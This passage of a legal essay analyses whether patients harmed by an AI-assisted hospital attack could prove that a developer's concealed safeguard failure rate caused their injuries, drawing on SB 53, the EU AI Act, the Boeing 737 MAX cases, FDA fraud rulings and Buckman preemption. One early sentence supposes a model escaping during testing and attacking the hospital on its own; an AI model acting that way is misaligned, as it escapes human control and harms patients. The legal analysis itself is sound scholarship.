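Some writers cited by the Institute for Law & AI read the Act more broadly. They think a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties throughout its development, although the Commission can't enforce them until the model is released. This reading would help the patients show a breach but not causation. If the model had escaped during testing and attacked the hospital by itself, the developer would have broken a duty by hiding the warning signs, but the Commission could not have enforced that duty in time.

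California's law goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. But developers decide how thoroughly to assess that risk, so a company that looks less closely has less to report. The state could not have ordered the company to stop the test in any case.

### Voluntary testing and the federal government

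The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, both government bodies, test some models before release by agreement with the developers. Neither has the legal power to block a release. A developer that hid "12 in 100" from them might have broken an agreement, and the patients could argue that it had told a half-truth like the one in *Randi W.* The patients would still have to show what the testers could have achieved by persuasion.

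There is some evidence that persuasion works. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. But those testers told OpenAI something it didn't know, whereas the hospital's developer lacked motivation, since it already knew about its failure rate and had chosen to hide it.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* found that none of the proposals in California and Congress for emergency shutdown powers had been enacted as of 23 November 2026. For now, no obvious statute supports a claim that a federal agency would have ordered the model off the market.

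### Whether the truth would have worked without a power to stop the release

Patients who can't point to such a power have to argue that someone who knew the truth would have acted without one. SB 53 makes this argument possible because it requires public disclosure, so a journalist, a customer or the hospital itself might have read the real figure.

The state would have had a weaker basis for a lawsuit if the developer had told the truth, because the attorney general would have had no false statement to sue over. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction under California's general law against unfair business practices, but would have needed to persuade a judge that releasing the model was itself unlawful or unfair.

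The patients have a better argument based on the developer's own framework. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its framework. Suppose the framework promised not to release any model whose safeguards failed more than 5 times in 100. By publishing "12 in 100", the developer would have admitted to breaking the law, and many companies would delay a release to avoid that. The developer could instead have changed the promise, since the law allows changes if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it would then have had to explain publicly why it was weakening its safety rules just before a release, and it was evidently worried enough about appearances to lie.

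Publicity alone seems to work slowly. The Hugging Face breach in July alarmed the public far more than a failure rate in a technical document would. Governor Newsom ordered new safety recommendations on 18 September, including some measures from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations came out two months later, and the shutdown power was still only a proposal at the end of November. Companies can move faster than legislatures, but patients attacked a few weeks after the release would need evidence that this company would have done so.

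Weil and Arnold (2025) argue more generally, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that transparency achieves much of its value only when further action follows, such as regulation, better contracts or lawsuits. They compare this with climate change, where decades of reasonably clear science did not by themselves change how fossil fuel companies behaved. The comparison is a reason not to assume that disclosure would have been enough, though it is little evidence of how one developer would have reacted to one embarrassing number. Disclosure could even have made things worse, since attackers can also read a published failure rate.

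Customers might have demanded a repair before buying. Those who feared that attackers would use the model against their own systems would have had the strongest reason to. But most would have lost nothing from an attack on someone else's hospital, and the patients had no contract with the developer.

A government customer can act quickly. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense formally excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, four days after the defence secretary announced the plan. The dispute was about limits Anthropic had placed on military uses of its Claude model, not a test result. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A similar order against the developer in the hospital case would have cost it money but left the attacker with access to the model.

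The patients can combine these possibilities, because any one of them would have been enough. Suppose that publicity, a lawsuit, customers and informal pressure from officials each had a 15 percent chance of preventing the attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would have worked is then 48 percent, and the patients lose. They would win if each had a 16 percent chance, which brings the total to just over 50 percent. But the four are not really independent, since all of them depend on people finding "12 in 100" alarming, which lowers the combined chance. The patients would do better to prove one route thoroughly, and in California the best one is probably a specific promise in the developer's framework.

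## Proving what a regulator would have done

Even if the hospital's developer misled an agency that could withdraw its model, the patients must still show that the agency would have done so. A similar question arose after Boeing admitted deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes within five months that killed 346 people. In its *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found that the FAA would have required better pilot training if it had known the truth, and that this would have prevented both crashes.

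The finding clearly favors victims of concealment, but it rested on evidence that nobody contradicted, and a federal appeals court has rejected similar arguments about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### From a hidden software change to two crashes

The 737 MAX's engines differed from its predecessor's in size and position, which made the nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS originally activated only in a sharp, high-speed turn that no airline pilot would fly with passengers on board. Some time after June 2015, Boeing expanded it to work at much lower speeds, so it could also activate during take-off and landing.

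A group within the FAA decides how much extra training pilots need for a new version of a plane, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Pilots can complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours, while Level D would have meant time in a flight simulator. One of Boeing's chief technical pilots thought anything above Level B could cost the company and its customers tens of millions of dollars. Boeing employees hid the expansion of MCAS from the group, which chose Level B in July 2017. They also persuaded the group to leave MCAS out of its report.

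The judge reasoned that if the group had known about the expansion, it would have required Level D and described MCAS in its report, and that regulators and airlines abroad would have done the same. The judge concluded that the pilots of the two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, would then have known that MCAS could activate just after take-off, and would have switched it off and landed safely.

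The first step, that the group would have chosen Level D, had the most support. The judge cited a government statement of facts that Boeing had accepted in a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal that suspends a criminal charge while the company meets certain conditions. Two expert witnesses agreed: Christopher Keyes, who had held several positions at the FAA, and Vickie Norton, a pilot. The group had also ordered Level D simulator training once it had all the relevant information about MCAS.

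On the second step, Norton testified that foreign airlines follow the FAA because they regard it as the "gold standard". Boeing had acknowledged that most countries defer to the agency. The judge also mentioned that Boeing told Ethiopian Airlines in 2014 that it would need no more than Level B training. That statement is weaker evidence of what concealment caused, because Boeing made it before expanding MCAS.

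Norton testified that a trained crew could have saved both planes by using a set of cutout switches. An earlier crew had used the switches to save the same Lion Air plane, with help from a third pilot who happened to be on board. This is good evidence that the switches worked. It is weaker evidence that training would have saved the planes, since that crew had an extra pilot, not better instruction.

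The judge treated each step as established before moving to the next and didn't multiply the probabilities. But there was no contrary evidence, so the judge could reasonably have considered every step very likely.

The hospital's patients would also have more to prove than the families did. The training group had to choose some level, so the dispute in the families' case was about which one it would have chosen. The European Commission doesn't approve AI models before release, so the patients would have to show both that it would have opened a case it had no obligation to open and that it would have chosen a strong enough remedy.

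### The faulty sensor and the first crash

The Justice Department opposed the families to defend its deal with Boeing. It pointed out that an incorrectly installed sensor on the Lion Air plane had made a false activation of MCAS more likely, and that the plane had other maintenance problems. The judge replied that events often have several causes. This is correct under the but-for test, because if the crash needed both a bad sensor and an untrained crew, removing either would have prevented it.

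The department also argued, more convincingly, that the original deception no longer mattered by the time the Ethiopian flight crashed in March 2019, because the whole aviation community already knew about the danger. The first crash, in October 2018, had revealed what MCAS could do, and within weeks the FAA issued an emergency directive that included some instructions for deactivating it.

The judge answered that the directive didn't prove that the Ethiopian pilots had all the information they needed, and that Boeing employees were still misleading the FAA during its investigation. The judge seems to have required the government to prove that the pilots knew enough, although the families had the burden of proving causation. That is defensible if a party that alleges an intervening cause has to support it with evidence.

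The directive is also evidence of how the FAA would have responded to the truth. After one crash, when the agency knew part of the truth, it issued written instructions but did not immediately require simulator training. A lawyer for Boeing could have argued that the FAA would have done no more if it had known the full truth before any crash. The families' best reply is that the part the FAA didn't know mattered, and that choosing a training level for a new plane is a different decision from writing an emergency notice.

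The judge also rejected the department's argument about foreseeability, which was that the employees did not know how the expanded software would behave in practice. The judge found it enough that they could foresee the general danger of lying to a safety agency about pilot training. On this reasoning, the AI developer would not need to have foreseen an attack on a hospital in particular.

### What the ruling left open

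The ruling awarded no damages, but it allowed the families to assert rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, such as the right to confer with prosecutors about a deal. Boeing had already agreed to set up a $500 million fund for the victims' heirs and relatives. In February 2023 the court refused to set the deal aside.

The families had to meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, which makes the ruling more relevant to a damages claim. But neither Boeing nor the government contradicted the families' factual evidence or formally challenged their experts, and an AI developer that had admitted nothing would probably do both.

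Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, one of Boeing's chief technical pilots, with fraud for allegedly misleading the FAA. Stacey Klein, an FAA official, testified that Forkner had lied to her about when MCAS could activate, the Star-Telegram reported. Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS. The jury deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting him on four counts of wire fraud, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. An update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* gives the date of the verdict as 23 March 2022.

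The acquittal is consistent with the ruling seven months later, because prosecutors had to prove Forkner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the defence was about what he knew. But an AI developer could use the same defence. The employee who wrote "1 in 100" might never have seen the real figure, and the engineers who knew it might never have spoken to the regulator. The patients would then have to persuade the court to combine what the engineers knew with what the company reported, even if no single employee had lied.

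The criminal case against Boeing never reached trial. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court rejected a proposed plea agreement in December 2024 and dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. The families then asked the federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to intervene. It refused on 31 March 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, for reasons unrelated to causation. It held that the challenge to the 2021 deal was moot because Boeing had broken the deal, that prosecutors had respected the families' rights when they negotiated a new one, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The judges mentioned in passing that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes, but they did not consider what the FAA would have done.

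The families' civil trials didn't settle that question either. In November 2021 Boeing agreed to compensate the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021), limited any trial to the amount of compensation and ended the gathering of evidence about liability. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing admitted it had produced a plane with an unsafe condition that was the proximate cause of the crash. All but two of the families who had sued accepted these terms. The admission concerned the plane, so the families did not have to prove anything about the FAA.

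Several juries have since set damages. *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (Yamat, 2026) reports that award and another of $28.45 million in November 2025. A jury awarded a third family $29 million in August (BSS, *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family*, 2026). Lawyers for the family awarded $49.5 million plan to appeal the dismissal of its punitive damages claims against Boeing executives and suppliers (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family*, 2026).

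LOT Polish Airlines took the alleged deception to a civil jury in Seattle and lost. It sought $153 million from Boeing for losses it blamed on the grounding of its planes. The jury deliberated for three hours after a two-week trial (Catchpole, 2026). ch-aviation's *Jury rejects LOT fraud claims against Boeing in MAX case* reports that the jury found LOT had not proved fraudulent misrepresentation or concealment by "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. LOT claimed that Boeing had deceived the airline itself, so this jury didn't decide how the FAA would have responded to the truth either.

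### When an agency hears the allegations and does nothing

The appeals court rejected such arguments about the FDA in lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of what they recover.

Jeffrey D'Agostino had been a sales representative for the medical device maker ev3, which sold Onyx, a liquid that blocks malformed blood vessels in the brain before surgery. He alleged that ev3 had won FDA approval for Onyx in 2005 by overstating the training it would give doctors, disclaiming uses it later promoted, and omitting safety problems with the same molecule in another device. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, paid for procedures using Onyx only because the FDA had approved it. D'Agostino argued that the false statements to the FDA had therefore caused the payments.

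The court dismissed the claim before trial. Judge Kayatta (2016), in *D'Agostino v. EV3, Inc., et al*, wrote that the statements had to have changed the FDA's decision, and that alleging they "could have" influenced it was not enough. Six years after D'Agostino raised the allegations, the FDA had neither recalled nor relabelled Onyx, although it had the power to suspend or withdraw the product's approval. Without official action by the FDA, the court found that the claim failed on causation.

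Kayatta also worried about proof. Experts for each side would have to "read someone's mind", and it was unclear whose. Former officials might disagree with current ones. A jury of six could effectively take a product off the market when the FDA itself saw no reason to. The court compared these effects to the problems that have led courts to bar fraud-on-the-agency claims under state law, but it based its decision on causation, not preemption.

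One detail of the case favoured D'Agostino. Members of the expert panel that advised the FDA had called the training "critically important", and some warned that they would recommend rescinding approval if the company ignored their advice on monitoring. They said this before there was a lawsuit that could bias them, so it is better evidence than most later testimony. But the panel could only advise, and the FDA's later inaction suggests that it might not have followed that advice.

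Seven months later the same court went further in *United States ex rel. Nargol v. DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc* (Kayatta, 2017). Two doctors alleged that DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had misled the FDA about a metal hip replacement. The doctors had told the FDA about every aspect of the design they considered substandard, and it left the device on the market until DePuy discontinued it in 2013. Kayatta called it compelling evidence against the doctors that an agency with strong investigative powers had heard their case and not changed its position. The court did let them pursue a separate claim that many of the hips differed from the design the FDA had approved, which they could prove without guessing what the agency would have done.

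The U.S. Department of Justice is more open to such evidence. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Neither Party*, filed in D'Agostino's case, it argued that a jury may properly hear evidence of how an agency would have acted if it had known the truth. It warned that a rule against such evidence could defeat even a lawsuit in which the government itself said it had been misled. But the department expected successful claims to be rare, because the lie would have to hide a problem serious enough to change the agency's decision. It also accepted that but-for causation would not be enough if the link between the lie and the payment was too remote.

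The department later defended this kind of claim again in a case about blood glucose test strips. According to Sidley's *DOJ Defends Viability of Fraud-on-the-FDA Theory in Statement of Interest*, the department argued that a maker could be liable for hiding defects that would have prompted a recall. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has also let a whistleblower pursue a claim that a drug maker misled the FDA. Kayatta objected that the Ninth Circuit had offered no way to prove what the FDA would have done.

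Courts should hear the evidence, as the department argues, and the FDA's inaction can be very damaging to a claim, as Kayatta says. But a court should be careful about turning the inference from inaction into a rule. An agency deciding whether to withdraw a device has to consider the doctors and patients who already rely on it, which it did not have to do when deciding whether to approve it. It also has to decide whether to believe a whistleblower's allegations, which would have been unnecessary if the application had been truthful.

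### Whether action after a disaster shows what an agency would have done before

After the truth came out, the FAA required simulator training, while the FDA took no action against the devices. The FAA's response is less informative about what it would have done without the concealment, because by the time it acted, it had seen planes crash as well as learned about the expansion of MCAS.

Suppose 100 out of 200 regulators would have acted on a true report before any disaster. After a disaster, 99 of those 100 act, and so do 80 of the others, because the deaths and publicity make it hard not to. Of the 179 that act, 99, or 55 percent, would have acted earlier, which is only slightly more than the 50 percent in the whole group. Of the 21 that still do nothing, only one would have acted earlier. The numbers are invented, but whenever a disaster pushes reluctant regulators into acting, a regulator's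 action afterwards is only weak evidence that it would have acted earlier, though inaction is strong evidence that it would not have.

A regulator's action after a disaster is better evidence of what it would have done earlier when the action is specific to the hidden fact. President Trump ordered the grounding of all 737 MAX planes in the United States three days after the second crash. Almost any serious defect might have led to that order, so it is weak evidence about pilot training. The order for simulator training is much more relevant, because the hidden fact was about when pilots might have to deal with MCAS. Evidence of how the training group had treated comparable changes to other planes would have been better still, since no crash would have influenced those decisions.

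An agency's inaction after learning the concealed result is strong evidence that it would also have done nothing had it known earlier. This holds only if the agency had the power to act, it believed the new information, and the danger still existed. California's inaction after learning of "12 in 100" would show nothing, because the state had no power to restrict the model. Inaction by the Commission would be a more serious problem for the patients, but they could still answer it if the developer had repaired the safeguards by then, because the Commission would have had no reason to order a recall.

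### The patent office and the standard it applies

American patent law has a way to assess what an agency would have done without establishing what any official was thinking. An applicant who deliberately deceives the US patent office about something important can lose the right to enforce the patent. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the federal court that hears patent appeals considered a patent on test strips for measuring blood glucose. The applicant had told the US office that an earlier patent meant one thing, without revealing that it had told the European office something different.

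The court ruled that hidden information is normally important enough to count as "material" only if the office would not have granted the patent claim had it known. To decide this, a judge applies the office's own rules, including its standard of proof, to the full facts. Patent law sets out when an invention is new enough to deserve protection, so the judge can largely repeat the examiner's task, regardless of whether the particular examiner was strict or tired.

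This approach works less well when an agency has discretion. A patent examiner must reject a claim that fails the legal test, but the Commission may choose among a dialogue, a request for better safeguards and a recall. If the law banned from the market any model whose safeguards failed more than 5 times in 100, a judge could apply that rule to a failure rate of 12 in 100 almost as easily as patent law. Without such a rule, the judge can establish which options the Commission had, but not which it would have chosen.

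The court also made an exception for egregious misconduct, such as filing an affidavit that the applicant knows to be plainly false. Such a lie is material even without proof that the truth would have changed the outcome. The court reasoned in part that people are unlikely to go to great lengths to deceive unless they expect the lie to affect the outcome. Merely failing to mention an earlier invention does not count as egregious misconduct.

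Under a similar exception, the developer's "1 in 100" would look much worse than silence about the test. The exception would establish that the lie was important, which is enough to make a patent unenforceable, but the patients would still need to show that a regulator would have acted in time to protect a hospital. A court could decide that deliberate lies deserve special treatment in injury cases too, but it would have to justify making the developer pay for harm that the lie might not have caused.

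### What evidence exists for AI regulators

The patients could draw on several kinds of evidence, though some of them hardly exist yet for AI.

| Evidence | Main weakness | Available for AI in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's admissions | Companies seldom make them without a prosecution or settlement | Only if an authority pursues the developer |
| The developer's private messages about the regulator | They may show fear of an unlikely response | Yes, if the messages survive |
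| A published rule or threshold | The agency may have discretion not to enforce it | In part, through the EU code and developers' own frameworks |
| The agency's past decisions | Few cases are closely comparable | Very few |
| Testimony from officials | Hindsight and a wish to avoid blame | Few officials, with little experience of using their powers |
| Testimony from outside experts | Each side can hire its own | Yes, but with little record to study |
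| What the agency did after the harm | A disaster changes an agency's priorities | Only after an incident, and only where the agency has powers |

Past decisions would normally be the best evidence, because an agency makes them without knowing about the later lawsuit, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers over AI models for only four months. The patients could ask an expert to compare the Commission with the FAA or the FDA, but the comparison would be loose because those agencies approve many products before sale and have done so for decades.

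An official from the AI Office could testify about what the office would have done if it had been told "12 in 100". A court should take that testimony seriously, especially from the person who would have handled the file, but not simply accept it. After a disaster, officials have a reason to say they would have acted if the company had told them the truth. Forkner's lawyers told jurors that FAA officials, as well as Boeing, were looking for a scapegoat. The most valuable testimony would be backed by documents from before the attack, such as an internal note about what failure rate the office considered unacceptable.

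The developer's own messages may be the most useful evidence available, because companies study their regulators closely. An employee who changes "12" to "1" presumably thinks the real number would cause trouble. At Boeing, the concern about tens of millions of dollars in training costs suggests that employees took the possibility of a higher training level seriously.

A company may lie to avoid a response it considers unlikely. If a recall would cost the developer $500 million, even a 10 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $50 million. A message such as "they might pull the model" is therefore consistent with a probability far below one half. "They will pull the model if they see this" would be much stronger evidence, particularly from someone who dealt with the regulator regularly.

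A promise in the developer's published framework, such as the limit of 5 failures in 100, could partly make up for the lack of past decisions by giving the Commission a standard to apply. The patients could argue that officials would at least have demanded that the developer meet its own limit. Their argument would be stronger if the Commission had announced in advance what it would do when a developer exceeded such a limit. A court could then treat the case more like an application to the patent office, where the rules largely determine the outcome.

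## When courts will not ask what a regulator would have done

When a company deceives a federal agency, a US judge may refuse to consider even strong evidence of how the agency would otherwise have responded, because federal law can displace state law, including claims for damages (preemption). The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), brought by people who blamed their injuries on bone screws and on a lie to the FDA.

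### Why the Supreme Court rejected the bone screw claims

The manufacturer, AcroMed, twice asked the FDA to clear its device for spinal surgery through a fast route for products equivalent to older ones, and the FDA refused both times. With help from Buckman, a consulting company, AcroMed then split the device into plates and screws, renamed them, and asked for clearance to use them in arm and leg bones. The FDA agreed in February 1986. Surgeons put the screws in spines anyway, since doctors may use a device for purposes the FDA hasn't approved. About 2,300 lawsuits followed. In many of them, patients argued that the companies had lied about the intended use and that the FDA would otherwise have kept the screws off the market.

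All nine justices ruled against the patients. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven of them, reasoned that policing fraud on a federal agency is a federal matter, because federal law governs the FDA's dealings with a manufacturer from start to finish. Courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on health and safety, but Rehnquist saw no reason to do so here.

Rehnquist then argued that the FDA needs flexibility in responding to fraud. It can investigate, seek an injunction or a civil penalty, seize the device or pursue a prosecution. In choosing among these, it tries to balance keeping dangerous devices off the market, getting equivalent ones onto it quickly and leaving medical decisions to doctors. A jury that awarded damages for a lie the FDA had decided to treat leniently would upset that balance. Congress had also reserved enforcement of the statute to the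 federal government.

The last argument was about how companies would react. Some might not seek clearance for a device with useful unapproved uses because they feared juries in 50 states. Others might send the FDA large amounts of information it neither wanted nor needed, in case a jury later found their disclosures inadequate, and this would slow down the fast route to clearance.

This argument is weakest when the lie is deliberate and simple. In the hospital case, an honest report would have had "12" where the false one had "1", so it would have been no longer. The argument is stronger for omissions, because juries decide after someone has been hurt, when a result that a company left out in good faith may look much more important than it did at the time.

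A year after the decision, *A Unified System for Ensuring Drug Safety* (Cave 2002), a Harvard student paper, proposed almost the opposite rule. The FDA would decide which drugs are safe, and complying with its rules would normally be a complete defence, but courts would hold manufacturers liable for withholding safety information from the agency. Cave's main reason was that the FDA cannot afford to search companies' records and has to rely on noticing inconsistencies in what they submit, whereas law firms working for a share of the damages will search them. For example, two firms went through millions of documents about the diet drug fen-phen.

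Cave has a good answer to Rehnquist's point about the FDA's powers, since an agency can't punish a lie it never discovers. The answer is weaker on the point about flexibility, because a jury could still punish a lie that the FDA had discovered and chosen to overlook.

### Stevens on causation, and why Silkwood was different

Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the patients should lose, but mainly because they couldn't prove causation. The FDA knew about the alleged fraud and had done nothing to remove the screws. In *D'Agostino*, the appeals court later drew the same inference from the FDA's inaction.

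Stevens would have allowed a claim if the FDA had itself found the fraud and taken the product off the market. A court would then not have to guess what the FDA would have done, and by awarding damages it would support the agency's decision instead of second-guessing it. The federal government had taken a similar position as recently as 1994. Stevens objected that the majority's rule would deny victims a remedy even when their lawsuit did the agency no harm. His own rule would still leave some victims without a remedy, because an agency with few staff may never make a finding of fraud.

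The patients had relied on *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), which allowed a state-law claim against a producer of plutonium fuel despite federal regulation of nuclear safety. Rehnquist distinguished *Silkwood* because it concerned a company's duty of care to an employee. The claims in *Buckman* alleged lies to an agency and existed only because federal law required the companies to make disclosures. In *Silkwood* there was also specific evidence that Congress did not want the promotion of nuclear energy to leave injured people without adequate remedies.

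The hospital's patients could therefore reduce the risk of preemption by suing over the careless release of a model with weak safeguards, a claim that resembles *Silkwood*. They could still use the hidden test result to prove what the developer knew. A claim that the false report kept a federal agency from acting would look much more like *Buckman*.

### Laws that protect approved drugs unless the maker lied

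Some states have deliberately made a drug company's liability depend on what the FDA would have done. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Warner-Lambert Co., LLC v. Kent* describes a Michigan law of this kind. The law protected the maker of an FDA-approved drug from product liability claims unless a patient showed both that the maker had intentionally withheld or misrepresented required information and that the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval if it had known the truth.

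The case involved Rezulin, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1997. The company withdrew it three years later at the FDA's request. Michigan patients alleged that the company had hidden reports of liver damage, heart damage and deaths. The FDA had made no finding that anyone deceived it.

In *Desiano*, the federal appeals court in New York let the patients try to prove the deception. It reasoned that Michigan was limiting ordinary product liability, which states have always controlled, rather than policing fraud on the FDA. The patients were suing over traditional wrongs such as defective design, so they had to prove more than a lie to the FDA to win. The court also regarded the fraud issue as part of a defence, not an element of the patients' claim.

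The Department of Justice replied that jurors would still have to guess how the FDA would have responded, and that the parties would still demand documents and testimony from FDA staff, leaving them less time to review drugs.

Other appeals courts agreed with the department's view. In *Garcia* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, held that federal law displaced the exception unless the federal government had itself found the fraud. It struck the exception and left the rest of the statute in force. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result on a Texas law in *Lofton* (2012). The Supreme Court split four to four in *Kent* in 2008, which left the New York court's decision in place without setting a precedent for other courts.

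Under *Garcia*, a company that lied to the FDA and was never caught was as safe from lawsuits as one that told the truth. This result was perverse because Michigan's legislators had offered companies protection on the condition that they were honest with the FDA, and the court removed the condition but kept the protection. The New York court's approach is closer to the legislators' bargain, although the department is right that it gives jurors the same difficult question as in *Buckman*.

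The department's objection to guesswork depends on who is suing. It did not object in *D'Agostino*, where the whistleblower sued under a federal statute, so there was no state law to displace.

### When the company has to prove what the FDA would have done

Courts do consider the FDA's hypothetical response when a company raises it as a defence. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), patients blamed the osteoporosis drug Fosamax for their thigh bone fractures and argued that Merck should have warned them. Merck answered that the FDA would have rejected the warning, so the company could not have obeyed both state and federal law.

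The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve the change. A judge decides whether the manufacturer has shown this, because the question is mainly what an agency's decision means legally, and judges are better equipped than juries to interpret that.

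A company that hid the relevant data can't meet this test, because it did not fully inform the agency. If a federal regulator one day controlled the warnings that come with AI models, a developer that had reported "1 in 100" could not excuse a weak warning by arguing that the regulator would have rejected a stronger one.

Under *Albrecht*, the developer would lose a defence, but the patients would still bear the burden of proving that a warning would have prevented the attack. They could not easily use the court's method to prove this, because it relies on what an agency formally decided after hearing the facts. If the developer's lie succeeds, the agency never makes such a decision.

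### What the Roundup decision means for hidden safety data

The Supreme Court gave federal approvals more force in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June the court ruled against him 7–2. A federal statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label.

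Durnell's claim was about a missing warning, not about deceiving the EPA. The majority discussed withheld information only when addressing the worry that new dangers might emerge after an approval. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that manufacturers must tell the EPA about newly discovered harmful effects and face civil and criminal penalties if they don't. The EPA can also demand more data, and anyone can ask it to cancel a product's registration. The majority did not mention *Buckman* or say whether a manufacturer that had hidden data would keep its protection.

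Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, thought that lawsuits help reveal information because the threat of liability encourages companies to keep track of the injuries their products cause. This is close to Cave's argument, and it exposes a weakness in the majority's answer, which is that penalties for withholding data deter a company only if it expects someone to find out.

A law firm's alert on the decision, *Supreme Court* by Targ, Leopold and colleagues (2026), lists fraud unrelated to a label's content among the claims that may survive. A plaintiff who argued that hidden data had led the EPA to approve a bad label would have a harder time, because Monsanto would still have had to use that label until the EPA changed it.

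### Whether these rulings apply to AI

No federal law requires developers to get approval for an AI model. A verdict for the hospital's patients would therefore not contradict a federally approved label or disturb a federal system for reviewing models. Hjelmaas writes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the Roundup decision is likely to matter for other statutes that combine a similar approval process with a similar preemption clause, but AI currently has neither.

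*Buckman* is an even poorer fit if the developer lied to a state agency. A developer's dealings with California's Office of Emergency Services begin and end under California law, and a state has an obvious interest in policing lies to its own officials. The developer could still adapt Rehnquist's practical arguments by pointing out that only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and that fear of lawsuits might lead companies to flood a small office with data. But these would be arguments about what California's legislature wanted, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

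The European Commission is not a federal agency either, so *Buckman* would not require an American judge to dismiss the claim. The judge might still be reluctant to let a jury decide how foreign officials would have used their discretion.

The developer would have its best argument for preemption if it had lied to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests some models by agreement. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and in *Buckman* Rehnquist did not regard fraud on federal agencies as a traditional concern of the states. However, the center can't block a release, so it has no balance of enforcement powers like the FDA's for a lawsuit to upset. That should be enough to distinguish *Buckman*, although the same lack of power makes causation hard to prove.

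If Congress created a federal regulator that could keep dangerous models off the market, the patients could argue that a truthful report would have led to a ban, which is the causal link they lack in California. But the more the new system resembled the FDA's, the more likely a court would be to dismiss that argument under *Buckman*.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that broadly displaces state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states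 whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The courts have not settled the dispute over Colorado's law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker version in May before any court ruled.

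Congress has considered several versions of a national rule. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

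The same two representatives sponsor the narrower FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law. On 19 November Trahan called for a weaker form of preemption that would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) does not expect Democratic control to end the patchwork of state laws but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

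If the FRONTIER Act passed as it stands, the patients could probably still sue for negligence, because negligence is generally applicable law. But if courts read the bill as displacing SB 53's disclosure rules, a developer in a later case could argue that if it hadn't lied, it would have lawfully stayed silent rather than reporting the truth.

The clause that preserves general law might also protect less than it seems to. In *Buckman* the Supreme Court repeated its earlier ruling that such a clause does not stop courts from finding that a state claim conflicts with a federal scheme. If Congress required developers to send their test results to a federal agency, a developer could accept that the clause preserves negligence law and still argue that federal law bars claims that it lied to the agency. Congress could prevent this argument by expressly allowing victims to bring such claims.

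### A safe harbour that deceit would remove

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposes a different kind of protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers could choose to join, and those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by users' misuse of their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable for fraud committed by phone, and worries that juries without expertise would otherwise set the first rules for AI.

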